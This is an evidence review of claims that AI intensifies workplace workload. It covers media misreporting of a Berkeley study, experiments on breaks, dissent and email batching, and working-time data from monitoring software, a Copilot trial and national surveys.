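Summaries may have attached figures from other surveys to the Berkeley study. *6 причин, почему ИИ заставляет нас работать больше* ("6 reasons why AI makes us work more"), Kopylova's article for the Russian site Lifehacker, moves from the company in the Berkeley study to a Slack survey of more than 5,000 people, in which 98 percent used AI for tasks they had never done before. Kopylova credits Slack, but a person or chatbot summarizing the article could easily keep the number and drop the credit.

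Invented benchmarks do more damage than vague warnings because managers can compare their own staff with them. Suppose a manager surveys 50 people and 20 say they feel burnt out. That is 40 percent, which looks reassuring next to 62 percent, so the manager might drop the matter even though nobody can identify the group behind the 62 percent. A better comparison would be with the same 50 people six months earlier, if the manager had surveyed them then.

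The breakdown by rank and the claim about power users would also lead a manager who believed them to check on junior staff and the keenest users of AI. Ranganathan and Ye published no comparison between ranks, or between heavy and light users. The manager could overlook an experienced engineer who rarely uses AI but reviews everyone else's AI-assisted code, even though that engineer might be the most overloaded person in the office.

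Kopylova's article contains a smaller error that also leaves out the engineers. According to the article, heads of teams in the study spend more time checking and correcting colleagues' work, but in the original, engineers do this. A manager who reads the Russian version will probably think of their own evenings spent proofreading AI-written reports, and may not think to consult the engineers.

### One study under several names

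Several outlets also misattributed the research. EMARKETER's *AI speeds output but expands workload and pressure* calls it a "Harvard Business Review field study", and *Dealing with the Impact of AI intesity*, from the IT supplier Insight, calls it a "Harvard study of 200 workers". Kopylova credits experts from Harvard Business Review and colleagues from Berkeley and Yale. Harvard Business Review only published the article. Ranganathan is an associate professor at Berkeley Haas and Ye is a doctoral student there, as Counts notes.

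Naming the wrong university matters mainly when someone reads several articles. A manager preparing a presentation on AI and workload may collect five or six, and the "Berkeley study", the "Harvard study" and the "Harvard Business Review field study" will look like three separate studies that agree. OMR's article could also be mistaken for an earlier, independent finding, because it is dated January 1, 2026, more than a month before the article it describes.

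The phrase "study of 200 workers" also makes the evidence look stronger. Small and ITPro, too, treat the company's headcount as the number of people the researchers followed. A manager who thinks researchers tracked 200 people for eight months may expect the results to include averages and error rates, and will be more willing to believe a percentage when one appears.

The Israeli news site Ynet attributes a sentence to Harvard Business Review that doesn't appear in the magazine's article. This is awkward for a manager who repeats the sentence to staff, because anyone who looks for it and can't find it will start to wonder about the rest of the advice.

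Readers can check a doubtful line in a few minutes against the text of Ranganathan and Ye (2026), which the organization Inspiring Workplaces reprinted in March in *AI Is Increasing Workload, Not Reducing It*. Inspiring Workplaces wrote its own summary above the text, including the claim that the new habits are "leading to cognitive overload and burnout", so readers need to scroll past the summary to find what the researchers themselves claimed.

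## What experiments say about pauses, interruptions and contact with colleagues

Ranganathan and Ye studied a company that hadn't adopted their three routines, so any evidence that the routines work has to come from other research. Psychologists and management researchers have run experiments on similar practices, including short breaks, required counterarguments and limits on checking email. Most of these experiments predate generative AI, and several relied heavily on students.

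Researchers often report the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, which compares the difference between two groups with how much people vary anyway:

*d* = (average with the change − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If breaks reduce fatigue by a *d* of 0.35, a random person who took a break has about a 60 percent chance of being less tired than a random person who didn't, compared with 50 percent if breaks had no effect.

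### Short breaks

*Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined experiments on breaks of ten minutes or less, covering 2,335 people in 22 samples. About half of the samples were students. People who took breaks had more energy (*d* = 0.36) and felt less tired (*d* = 0.35) than the control groups. These effects are small, but the one on fatigue was very consistent across studies.

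The effect on performance was weaker, at 0.16, and could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from −0.04 to 0.37, so on average breaks may help a little or do nothing, but probably don't do much harm. This gives limited support to Ranganathan and Ye's claim that pauses won't slow work overall, because the experiments measured things like correct answers, reaction times and numbers of ideas, not what a team finishes in a month.

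The results also depended on the task people were recovering from. Breaks improved performance on clerical tasks (*d* = 0.56, from only two samples) and creative tasks (*d* = 0.38, from three). On demanding cognitive tasks such as memory tests, the effect across nine samples was effectively zero (*d* = −0.09). Reviewing AI-written code is probably closest to the cognitive tasks, so managers have little reason to expect a five-minute break to make engineers better at it.

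Albulescu and colleagues suggest that people may need more than ten minutes to recover from very draining work. Longer breaks were associated with better performance, and each extra minute added about 0.07 to the effect. But the shortest breaks, of eight to ten seconds, all came from one set of memory experiments, so it's hard to tell whether breaks help less with demanding work or whether researchers happened to pair demanding work with very short breaks.

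The underlying studies have weaknesses too. Albulescu and colleagues rated only four of the 22 as at low risk of bias. They also left out two results that were too large to be believable, one of them a *d* of 13.43. Participants rated their own tiredness knowing whether they had just had a break.

Still, breaks have helped in some very demanding jobs. *Individual Determinants of Rest-Break Behavior in Occupational Settings* describes a randomized trial in which surgeons either took several short breaks during a three-hour operation or worked straight through. Those who took breaks felt less tired afterwards.

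All this is good evidence for rest, which is different from an intentional pause. Of the 22 samples, 19 tested breaks away from work, such as stretching or watching a film clip, and only one tested a purely work-related break, among nurses in Germany. Albulescu and colleagues also cite research in which people who did work-related things during their breaks had lower well-being and worse moods. This is only an association, and people having a bad day may be more likely to work through their breaks.

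The experiments support a proper lunch break much more strongly than a structured check on the team's direction. In the invented team of eight, stopping lunchtime prompting would probably reduce tiredness more than two decision pauses a week. One theory behind this research is that people recover when they're free of demands similar to those of their work. If that's right, a break spent waiting for an agent's answer does little good.

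### Required counterarguments

The decision pause, by contrast, is meant to improve decisions. Researchers have tested two ways of requiring counterarguments. Asking people to think of reasons against their own view works fairly well, but telling one member of a group to play devil's advocate mostly doesn't.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested whether arguing against oneself reduces bias. People tend to accept evidence that fits their beliefs and pick holes in evidence that doesn't. In two experiments with 150 participants, people judged evidence on a social issue and tested their impression of someone's personality. Prompting them to consider the opposite reduced their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This is useful for anyone who runs meetings, where it is easier to say "let's be objective about this" than to ask people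 to consider the opposite.

In *Designing to Debias*, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues tested a quick way to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. The participants were 1,221 managers and employees in the British public sector. They read two short fictional scenarios, setting a maximum number of days for answering a citizen's email in one and rating an employee's performance out of 100 in the other. Each scenario contained either a low number or a high one. Half the participants also had to give two reasons why that number was wrong.

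| Judgment | Number shown first | Average without giving reasons | Average after giving two reasons | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer an email | Low | 3.7 | 5.2 | 0.43 |
| Days to answer an email | High | 23.7 | 19.0 | 0.26 |
| Performance rating | Low | 69.7 | 71.7 | 0.23 |
| Performance rating | High | 88.2 | 81.6 | 0.76 |

Giving two reasons shrank the gap between the low and high groups from 20 days to just under 14, and from about 19 rating points to about 10. That is a large effect for a minute or two of work, but much of the bias remained.

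An office could use this when an AI system estimates, for example, that a new feature will take three days. Before agreeing to the date, everyone on the team could write down two reasons why it might take longer.

Nagtegaal and colleagues told people whether the number was too high or too low, so some participants may simply have adjusted their answers to match. A team considering a real plan doesn't know in advance which way the plan is wrong. The number of reasons people are asked for also matters. In an earlier experiment that Nagtegaal and colleagues cite, asking for two reasons reduced bias but asking for ten didn't, perhaps because people who struggle to think of a tenth reason conclude that they were right.

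The evidence on devil's advocates is much less encouraging. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment in which groups of four considered how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. The participants were separated by partitions and communicated only by computer. They all favored a low award. Each then saw messages that seemed to come from the other three, but the experimenters had written them in advance.

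In some groups, one of the three argued for a high award and appeared to mean it. In others, the same person made the same arguments, but the participants knew the experimenter had asked for them. Participants thought about both sides when the dissent seemed sincere, but the devil's advocate led them to think of more arguments for the view they already held. A decision pause should do the opposite.

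*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) used a management problem to test whether devil's advocates are less effective because nobody knows what they really think. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to agree with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. Groups that heard sincere dissent came up with more and better solutions, while the devil's advocates made no significant difference.

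The most striking result is for the devil's advocate who believed the argument. Everyone knew this person was sincere, and the script was the same as the sincere dissenter's. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked for the objection. Nemeth thinks people respond differently to someone playing a part, partly because there is no point in trying to change that person's mind.

Experienced staff respond similarly. *Productive conflict in group decision making (2002)* reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers who worked in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Including someone who really preferred a different option did more to prevent this than appointing a devil's advocate.

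Devil's advocates may still be useful in a group that already disagrees. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied people's tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. Groups did this less when their members had started with different preferences and one of them also played devil's advocate. This is relevant because AI makes it easy to keep a doubtful project going for another week.

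A required counterargument can work, but it depends on who has to produce it. If the manager picks a different person each week to object, the team may well become more certain of its plan. It would probably be better if everyone wrote down two reasons against the plan before anyone spoke, and the manager then asked who found those reasons convincing, though none of these experiments tested that combination. A team could also ask an AI system for the counterargument, but everyone knows it will argue either side on request, so the team may treat it much like an assigned devil's advocate.

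Counterarguments can take time as well. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people argue for a rival plan. The devil's advocate groups based their plans on better assumptions than the other groups did but took longer to write them. Every group had to use some form of dissent, so the experiment doesn't show how much time counterarguments add compared with having none.

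None of these experiments tested the other part of the decision pause, the explicit link to the organization's goals.

### Checking messages less often

The experiment closest to sequencing is Kushlev and Dunn's (2015) *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, which followed 124 adults for two weeks. In one week, participants had to switch off email alerts, keep their mailbox closed and check it only three times a day. In the other, they had to leave alerts on and check as often as they could. Kushlev and Dunn randomized the order of the weeks for each person.

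Participants came close to keeping within the limit, checking 4.7 times a day in the restricted week. They checked 12.5 times a day in the unlimited week and about 15 times a day before the study.

Their daily stress fell slightly, from 1.55 to 1.46 on a scale from 0 to 4. Kushlev and Dunn report an effect size (*d*) of 0.37, using a conversion for studies that test the same people under both conditions. Dividing the drop by the standard deviation of the stress scores gives about 0.16. Either way, the effect is small. At the end of each week, participants looked back on their stress, and their ratings were the same for both weeks.

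Participants rated their productivity almost the same in both weeks and answered about as many emails. This fits Ranganathan and Ye's claim that teams can maintain their throughput, but it isn't evidence that anyone will get more done.

Kushlev and Dunn caution that their result might be a fluke, because stress was the only one of many measures of well-being that improved consistently. They had also looked for people who felt overwhelmed by email and could choose when to check it. About two-thirds of the participants were students. The students felt less distracted by email in the restricted week, but the other participants didn't, which suggests the method may not work as well in an office.

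However, the experiment may underestimate the effect of a team norm, because participants changed their own habits while everyone around them still expected quick replies. Kushlev and Dunn suggest that the benefits could be larger if a whole team or company changed together, because that would also change what people expect of one another. According to UBC Psychology's *Checking your email less can help reduce stress*, Kushlev said organizations could help by encouraging staff to check email in chunks. This is essentially the argument for sequencing, although the experiment didn't test it.

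People who mute notifications can still interrupt themselves. Kushlev and Dunn cite an earlier diary study in which self-interruptions made up 40 percent of all interruptions at work. Suppose the invented team of eight avoids 640 interruptions a week but replaces 40 percent of them with self-interruptions. At two minutes per interruption, it would save just under 13 hours a week instead of a little over 21. Because the team spends 12 hours a week on pauses and check-ins, its net saving would be less than an hour.

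Batching may be harder with AI agents than with email, because an agent can sit idle until someone answers it. But someone who runs three agents may be interrupted far more often than Kushlev and Dunn's participants were, and so have more to gain from batching.

A company could test batching on its own staff. *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?* compares employees of a Dutch financial services organization who checked email in three batches a day with colleagues who checked it as usual, and measures emotional exhaustion and work engagement. A software company could use the same design for messages from AI agents, and could also count how much each team finished.

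### Whether AI narrows people's ideas

One argument for human grounding is that AI offers only a single perspective. Decent evidence suggests that AI makes different people's ideas more alike, but it also tends to improve each person's work, which complicates the argument.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote without help, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and the rest could get up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had used AI. They rated stories by writers with access to five ideas 8.1 percent more novel and 9.0 percent more useful (roughly, more publishable) than stories written without help. The gains were largest for the least creative writers and close to zero for the most creative.

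To see how alike the stories were, Doshi and Hauser converted each one into a long list of numbers called an embedding, which represents the meaning of a text. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each story's embedding **a** and the average embedding **b** of the other stories in its group:

similarity = 100 × (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| |**b**|)

The score is 100 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Access to one AI idea raised it by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of the stories written without AI covered a range of only 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range.

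Researchers have found the same pattern in other kinds of work. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss (2026)* describes three studies in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4, which is now an old model. *One Tool, One Taste? (2026)* describes a contest to solve a practical problem, in which people working alone had more novel solutions, while people working with AI had more feasible and valuable ones.

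*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence (2025)* cites a study of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyze their games. They played better but also converged on similar openings, which suggests that people become more alike when they all learn from the same source, whether or not that source is a chatbot.

If so, varying the source should help. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation (2025)* extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 story plots from ten AI personas, each created by instructing the AI to answer as a particular kind of person. The results suggest that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same AI in the same way, rather than from an inherent limit of the technology. A team could therefore recover some variety by changing its prompts, without holding another meeting.

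It's still hard to say how much variety a particular office would lose. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks (2026)* points out that earlier studies covered only a few combinations of AI agents, tasks and users.

Ranganathan and Ye are therefore about half right on this point. A designer who works alone with AI will probably come up with better ideas than before. But when a manager collects ideas from ten such designers, several are much the same. That repetition matters a lot for a brainstorm but hardly at all for a routine report.

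### Working with a colleague, with AI or with both

None of the experiments on similarity tested whether talking to colleagues helps. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) came closer in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned professionals to work alone or in pairs, and with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. In a one-day online workshop, participants developed solutions to real problems from their own business units, and experts scored them without knowing who had used AI.

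The working paper analyzes 776 people, and the later journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* analyzes 791. The journal version gives these results, with quality and emotions measured in standard deviations relative to people who worked alone without AI:

| Condition | Quality of solution | Share of solutions in the top 10% | Positive emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, without AI | 0 | 5.8% | 0 |
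| Pair, without AI | +0.24 | 9.5% | +0.27 |
| Alone, with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% | +0.46 |
| Pair, with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% | +0.64 |

The results on average quality count somewhat against the advice on human grounding. One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a colleague made almost no difference for someone who already had AI. For staff who didn't usually work on new products, working with a colleague but without AI barely helped (0.02), while having AI helped quite a bit (0.32).

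AI also seems to have broadened people's perspectives. Without it, researchers proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI. The software gave each person something like the other department's point of view, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI narrows people's views. But it also made the two groups' proposals more alike, which fits the other findings on similarity.

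Colleagues did matter for the very best work. Pairs with AI were the only group clearly more likely than people working alone without AI to produce a top-10-percent solution. They produced one about twice as often as individuals with AI, although that difference could just barely be due to chance.

People may also choose better without AI. Participants came up with five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50 percent of the time, compared with roughly 37 percent for people who had AI. Picking at random would give 20 percent. The researchers suggest this is because AI tends to affirm what people say, while colleagues naturally disagree. That would fit Nemeth's findings on sincere dissent, but the experiment didn't test the explanation. The AI users still ended up with better ideas overall because they had better ones to choose from.

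If the pattern holds, people may benefit most from talking when they choose between ideas. The invented team could let everyone draft ideas with AI, then use its half-hour of shared reflection on Friday to decide which to pursue, with laptops shut. This is a guess based on one result, but it is more specific than "protected time to connect".

The experiment is a limited test of human grounding. The pairs worked on a task for a day, whereas a check-in might last ten minutes and involve no task. People felt better after a day with AI, but many had signed up to learn about it, and enthusiasm after a workshop is weak evidence of how isolated they would feel after six months of working this way. Procter & Gamble had also given money to the Harvard institute involved, and four of the authors work for the company.

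Conversation may help simply by giving people a rest. *Individual Determinants of Rest-Break Behavior in Occupational Settings* also describes a study of administrative staff who felt less tired in the hour after a short break of their own choosing. Their breaks included having a drink, moving around or talking to someone about things other than work. If human grounding helps by giving people a rest, a chat about the weekend may do more good than a structured dialogue about the product.

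### A verdict on each routine

| Routine | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional pauses | Partly supported | Thinking of reasons against one's own view reduces bias, but assigned devil's advocates do little, and the evidence on tiredness is about rest |
| Sequencing | Partly supported | Checking email less often slightly reduced daily stress and didn't change how productive people felt |
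| Human grounding | Untested | Experiments have compared ways of working on a task, not the effect of protected time to talk |

None of the routines is fully supported, because none of these experiments tested one on a team using AI in its daily work. Sequencing comes closest, since a company could adopt almost exactly what Kushlev and Dunn tried. But its benefit is also the smallest, so batching probably won't fix an overloaded team.

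Human grounding is the hardest recommendation to assess. There is evidence that AI makes people's ideas more alike, which is the problem human grounding addresses, but that evidence doesn't show that check-ins solve it. Check-ins take little effort, so a manager who likes the idea doesn't need to wait for a trial. It would make sense to start with meetings where people choose between ideas.

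## What working-time records and workplace trials show

The advice from the Berkeley study is only useful to managers whose staff are taking on too much. Ranganathan and Ye didn't measure hours, but other researchers have measured working time at thousands of workplaces, using monitoring software, tax records, diaries and a large randomized trial. The studies with better comparison groups mostly don't find that AI users work much longer days, although the most eye-catching figures suggest they do. None of these better-controlled studies measured how demanding each hour had become.

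### Three years of activity data

ActivTrak sells software that employers use to monitor staff. The software records which applications people use and for how long. ActivTrak (2026) analyzed more than 443 million hours of this activity data from 163,638 employees at 1,111 customer companies.

| Daily average | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Workday | 8h 53m | 8h 44m |
| Productive time | 6h 17m | 6h 36m |
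| Collaboration | 39m | 52m |
| Multitasking | 1h 23m | 1h 33m |
| Length of a focused session | 14m 23s | 13m 7s |

People did slightly more work in a slightly shorter day, with more interruptions. That resembles work intensification, but the averages include people who never used AI. In 2025, AI tools took up 0.8 percent of total hours, about four minutes of an eight-hour day, so much of the change probably had other causes.

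ActivTrak also compared 10,584 people at 376 companies in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Their time in email rose by 104 percent, in chat and messaging by 145 percent, and in business management tools by 94 percent. Time spent did not fall in any category. ActivTrak called the data "unambiguous" and concluded that AI "does not reduce workloads."

This comparison follows the same people, which is a strength, but ActivTrak describes no comparison group. Someone's email can double because they changed jobs within the company or came back from leave. The figures are also hard to reconcile. ActivTrak's press release, *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), reports that time in every category rose by at least 27 percent. If those categories covered six hours of work a day, people would have added more than an hour and a half. Yet the full report puts the increase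 in collaboration time at only 5 percent, even though it counts chat as collaboration. One possible explanation is that many of these people were new to their jobs, or to the monitoring software, during the first 180 days.

The figure on focused work is more convincing. AI users' focused time fell by 9 percent, or 23 minutes a day, while that of non-users hardly changed. A trend that affected everyone equally can't explain that difference, but promotions might, if people who move into busier roles also tend to take up AI.

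Some of this detail did not reach managers. Burleigh (2026), in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees*, told Fortune's readers that time spent on "every job responsibility" had risen sharply. But ActivTrak sorts time by type of software, and time in an email program doesn't show whether anyone has gained a responsibility.

### What the software counts as work

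ActivTrak defines a workday as the time between the first and last activity on a person's computer. Someone who works from nine to five and sends a "quick last prompt" at eight in the evening has an 11-hour workday by this measure. The prompt adds three hours to the record, even if it takes less than a minute.

Productive time is a narrower measure that counts only time in applications and websites classed as productive, so it leaves out phone calls and conversations away from the screen. This could make AI appear to add work when it only moves work onto the screen. If a product manager used to walk over to an engineer's desk with a question and now asks a chatbot, the software records extra activity, although the task is the same.

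ActivTrak's measure of burnout risk is also based on hours, and covers people who spend more than 75 percent of their time well over the daily goal their employer sets for productive hours. The share of employees at risk fell by 22 percent between 2023 and 2025, to 5 percent. This is mildly reassuring about extreme hours, but an employer could lower the figure by raising the goal.

### The 90-minute gap

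In October 2026, ActivTrak published a second analysis, *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026). It covered 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies from April 1 to September 25. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026), AI users' workdays averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours, compared with 7.6 for non-users. These figures again measure the time from first to last activity.

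Heavy users, who spent more than 45 minutes a day in AI tools over at least five sessions, did 18 minutes more after-hours work than non-users. But the share of their day that fell outside scheduled hours was almost the same, at 32.3 percent compared with 31.9 percent for non-users. Because even non-users did nearly a third of their work after hours, the category probably includes a lot of ordinary flexible working.

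Heavy users also switched between applications 15 percent more often, but this amounted to only about one extra switch every seven hours (1.1 an hour compared with 0.95). Their uninterrupted sessions lasted 37.8 minutes, compared with 48.2 for light users. Both are far longer than the 13 minutes in the March report, so ActivTrak seems to have changed how it measures focus.

Earlier in the year, ActivTrak had reported quite different results in *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026), which followed 120,620 people at 1,009 of the company's customers from late 2025 to mid-2026. The 2 percent who had built AI most deeply into their work had workdays of 6 hours 46 minutes, 19 minutes shorter than those of people who used it for routine tasks. Altemus wrote that deep integration "drives shorter workdays". In a still earlier ActivTrak report, reprinted in HRTechCube's *Workers Boost Productivity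 with Shorter, Efficient Days*, AI users' days were only eight minutes longer.

The gap went from eight minutes to 90, so it probably depends heavily on who is in the sample and how the company defines an AI user. The March report counted 80 percent of employees as users, while the mid-year analysis counted 43 percent.

ActivTrak has a commercial interest in these results, but that interest doesn't clearly favor longer or shorter days, because either result gives employers a reason to buy software that measures AI use. In March, the company urged leaders to close an "AI Measurement Gap". In August, its chief executive argued in *ActivTrak CEO* (Farris, 2026) that moderate AI use suits most employees and that leaders need "more visibility" into how AI changes work.

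### Busy people may simply use more AI

AI users can work much longer hours than non-users even if AI has no effect on hours. Suppose a company has 50 people in busy jobs who work nine hours a day and 50 in quieter jobs who work seven and a half. Forty of the busy people use AI, because they have more to get through, but only ten of the others do. The AI users then average 8.7 hours and the non-users 7.8, so AI appears to add 54 minutes a day even though it hasn't changed anyone's hours.

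ActivTrak's definition of heavy use makes this problem worse. Someone at a computer for nine hours has more chances to spend 45 minutes with AI than someone there for five. Part-time staff and people who spend the afternoon in a workshop will tend to be counted as light users or non-users.

Following the same people over time helps only if it shows what changed when they started using AI. Altemus found that AI users had about 17 minutes more productive time a day than non-users for three consecutive quarters. Altemus takes this steady gap as evidence that the gains are lasting, but it would also appear if AI users had always been slightly busier. The October analysis compared different people over the same six months, so it can't rule this out either.

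### Giving out Copilot by lottery

A randomized trial deals with this problem by assigning the tool at random. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Word, to a random half of 7,137 workers for six months. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compares the two halves using Microsoft's logs.

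| Hours a week | Average before | Effect of having access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.65 | −1.29 ± 0.37 | −3.56 ± 0.86 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.19 | −0.30 ± 0.11 | −0.83 ± 0.25 |
| Blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.18 | +1.44 ± 0.41 | +3.96 ± 1.02 |
| Teams meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 ± 0.09 | +0.19 ± 0.22 |
| Word | 1.63 | +0.11 ± 0.19 | +0.24 ± 0.41 |

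The ± figures are 95 percent margins of error. The last column estimates the effect on people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks because their firm gave it to them. This effect is larger because many people with access rarely used Copilot.

Regular users in the trial spent 31 percent less time on email and did less of it in the evening, though they replied to about as many threads as before. In ActivTrak's before-and-after comparison, email time doubled. The trial is much better evidence, because any other changes at the participating firms affected both halves of the trial.

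Time in meetings didn't measurably change. Microsoft's companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), suggests that when AI makes meetings more useful, people may move more work, such as brainstorming, into them. If so, that added work would use up the time AI saves in meetings.

Dillon and colleagues saw little sign of task expansion. Workers completed 0.76 documents a week before the trial, and access to Copilot added 0.03, with a margin of error of 0.05. The researchers conclude that people didn't take on new responsibilities. That conclusion may be too strong, because the logs don't record what people wrote. If a designer started writing code in another program, these figures wouldn't include that work.

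The trial could also have missed the cycle Ranganathan and Ye describe, in which people work faster because they see their colleagues doing so. The typical participant had only one close coworker with Copilot. Results were similar for people who had more, but even among them, only 37 percent of close colleagues had access on average. The trial doesn't measure total working hours. Three of its four authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

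### Working hours in Denmark and Korea

Denmark has better records of hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of chatbot use to administrative data and found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, ruling out effects larger than 1 percent. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), an updated version, also found no effect but ruled out only effects larger than 2 percent. Their latest survey has responses from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers.

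The researchers compared how hours changed for people who took up chatbots and for similar people who didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, keeps people who always worked long days from distorting the result. The result can still be wrong if the two groups' hours were already changing differently before the first group took up chatbots.

Two percent of a 37-hour week is about 44 minutes a week, while ActivTrak's smallest gap in October was 48 minutes a day. The Danish result held even for people who used chatbots daily, and none of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect.

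The main weakness is that the data cover only recorded hours. They come from a register compiled by the tax authorities, which would probably miss an unpaid hour of prompting in the evening. The records also end in December 2024.

Jobs did change within those hours. Roughly 17 percent of chatbot users whose employers promoted AI had taken on entirely new tasks because of it, compared with about 8 percent of those whose employers did nothing to promote it. The new tasks included drafting content, checking AI output and writing usage policies. Most users (85 percent) put the time they saved into other work. So the Danish study is evidence against longer recorded hours, but it doesn't rule out intensification. If AI saves someone an hour and they fill it with harder work, their day gets more demanding but their recorded hours stay the same.

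*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports, from a representative survey of workers in South Korea, that 51.8 percent used generative AI for work and that it reduced working time by 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. People who saved more time didn't produce noticeably more. They seem to have mostly taken the saved time as leisure at work, which is close to the opposite of what Ranganathan and Ye observed.

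### Longer hours in American diaries

The US time-use study by Jiang and colleagues is the strongest evidence that AI lengthens working hours. Besides the 3.75-hour increase after ChatGPT, they found a gap of 2.25 hours a week between occupations with high and low AI exposure from 2004 to 2023. About half of that gap remained when they looked at changes within occupations. The lost leisure was mostly time away from screens, such as socializing and traveling.

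The diaries have an advantage over the Danish register because they include work that people do at home. Hours may therefore have grown in ways that employers didn't record.

However, the diaries don't show who used AI. Jiang and colleagues estimated exposure by comparing descriptions of each occupation's tasks with the text of AI patents. Each person described only one day, so the study compares different people in different years. The sample also includes some unemployed people, classed by their last occupation, so average hours can rise because more of them find jobs.

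The increase after ChatGPT is also suspiciously large. Dillon and colleagues cite a survey in which 24 percent of US workers used generative AI at work by August 2024, months after the diaries end. Suppose AI users made up 25 percentage points more of the workforce in the highly exposed occupation than in the less exposed one. For those extra users alone to produce a gap of 3.75 hours, each would have had to work 15 more hours a week. That isn't believable, so either AI lengthened the days of many people who didn't use it, or something else was happening in those occupations.

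### Developers under a "2x mandate"

A more recent study covers people much more like the engineers in the Berkeley study. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows software developers at a company with a "2x mandate" for AI. It compares each developer's activity before and after adopting AI, using the times when they submitted or reviewed code.

Developers' active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month. The share of their activity that fell more than five hours from their normal time of day rose from 7 percent to 11 percent. They also submitted about 36 percent more sets of code changes, and the extra active days account for at most a third of that increase. After adjustment for changes over time that affected everyone, the increase in submissions was only about 15 percent.

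Even these modest estimates of the change in working time are probably too high. Each code submission leaves a timestamp, so a developer who submits more will seem to work on more days even if their hours stay the same. ActivTrak's measure of the workday has the same problem, since more activity makes it more likely that some of it will fall early or late.

### Why the results differ

How heavily people used AI explains less than one might expect. Daily chatbot users in Denmark didn't have longer recorded working hours, and regular Copilot users did less email in the evening. But some workers in the Berkeley study ran several agents in parallel, which is much heavier use than asking a chatbot for help every day.

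Whether people chose AI or were given it probably matters more. Employees in the Berkeley study chose how much to use it, whereas a lottery decided who got access in the Copilot trial. The trial is therefore a better guide to what happens when a company gives AI to a broad group of willing staff. It is less useful for understanding the most enthusiastic users, because the average would barely change if five people in a hundred started working every evening.

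Employers also differ in how hard they push AI. In Denmark, new tasks were about twice as common where the employer promoted chatbots, and the developers who became active on more days worked under a mandate. A firm that tells people to double their output should expect different results from one that gives them an email assistant and makes no demands.

The age of the tools may be the biggest difference. The Copilot trial and the Danish records both end in 2024, when most people used AI to draft or summarize text. That kind of assistant speeds up work a person already has, but an agent can also start work that nobody would otherwise have done, which someone then has to check. So the older studies are weak evidence about a team that runs agents all day, however good their comparison groups are.

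### What each pattern would mean for a manager

If people's days are really getting longer, the team needs limits on hours, such as a time after which nobody expects a reply. Before imposing them, the manager should check whether the *same* people are working later than they did before, because ActivTrak's 90-minute gap isn't a good enough reason.

A cut-off time wouldn't help a team that fits the Danish pattern, because its hours haven't changed. The manager needs to know what people are doing with the time they save. An accountant who spends it talking to clients may not need a new norm, but one who spends it correcting colleagues' AI-written reports might need a limit on how many arrive each week.

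Some teams will have no workload problem. If staff take the saved time as breaks, as in Korea, their jobs have become a little easier, and extra check-ins would use up some of that time. Regular Copilot users gained four hours a week free of email without any team rule about notifications. An office where this happens has little need to batch its email, though it may still want to batch questions from agents. If a mandate is causing the extra work, changing the mandate is a more direct remedy than adding pauses.

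A company can find out which pattern it has by introducing a new tool in stages. For example, it could give a coding agent to 30 randomly chosen people in January and to another 30 in March, then compare the two groups in February on late-evening activity, open tasks per person and hours spent reviewing others' work. With small groups, though, it could detect only large effects. Evening email varied so much between people in the Copilot trial that a simple comparison of two groups of 30 would have a margin of error of almost an hour a week, three times the effect of having access to Copilot.

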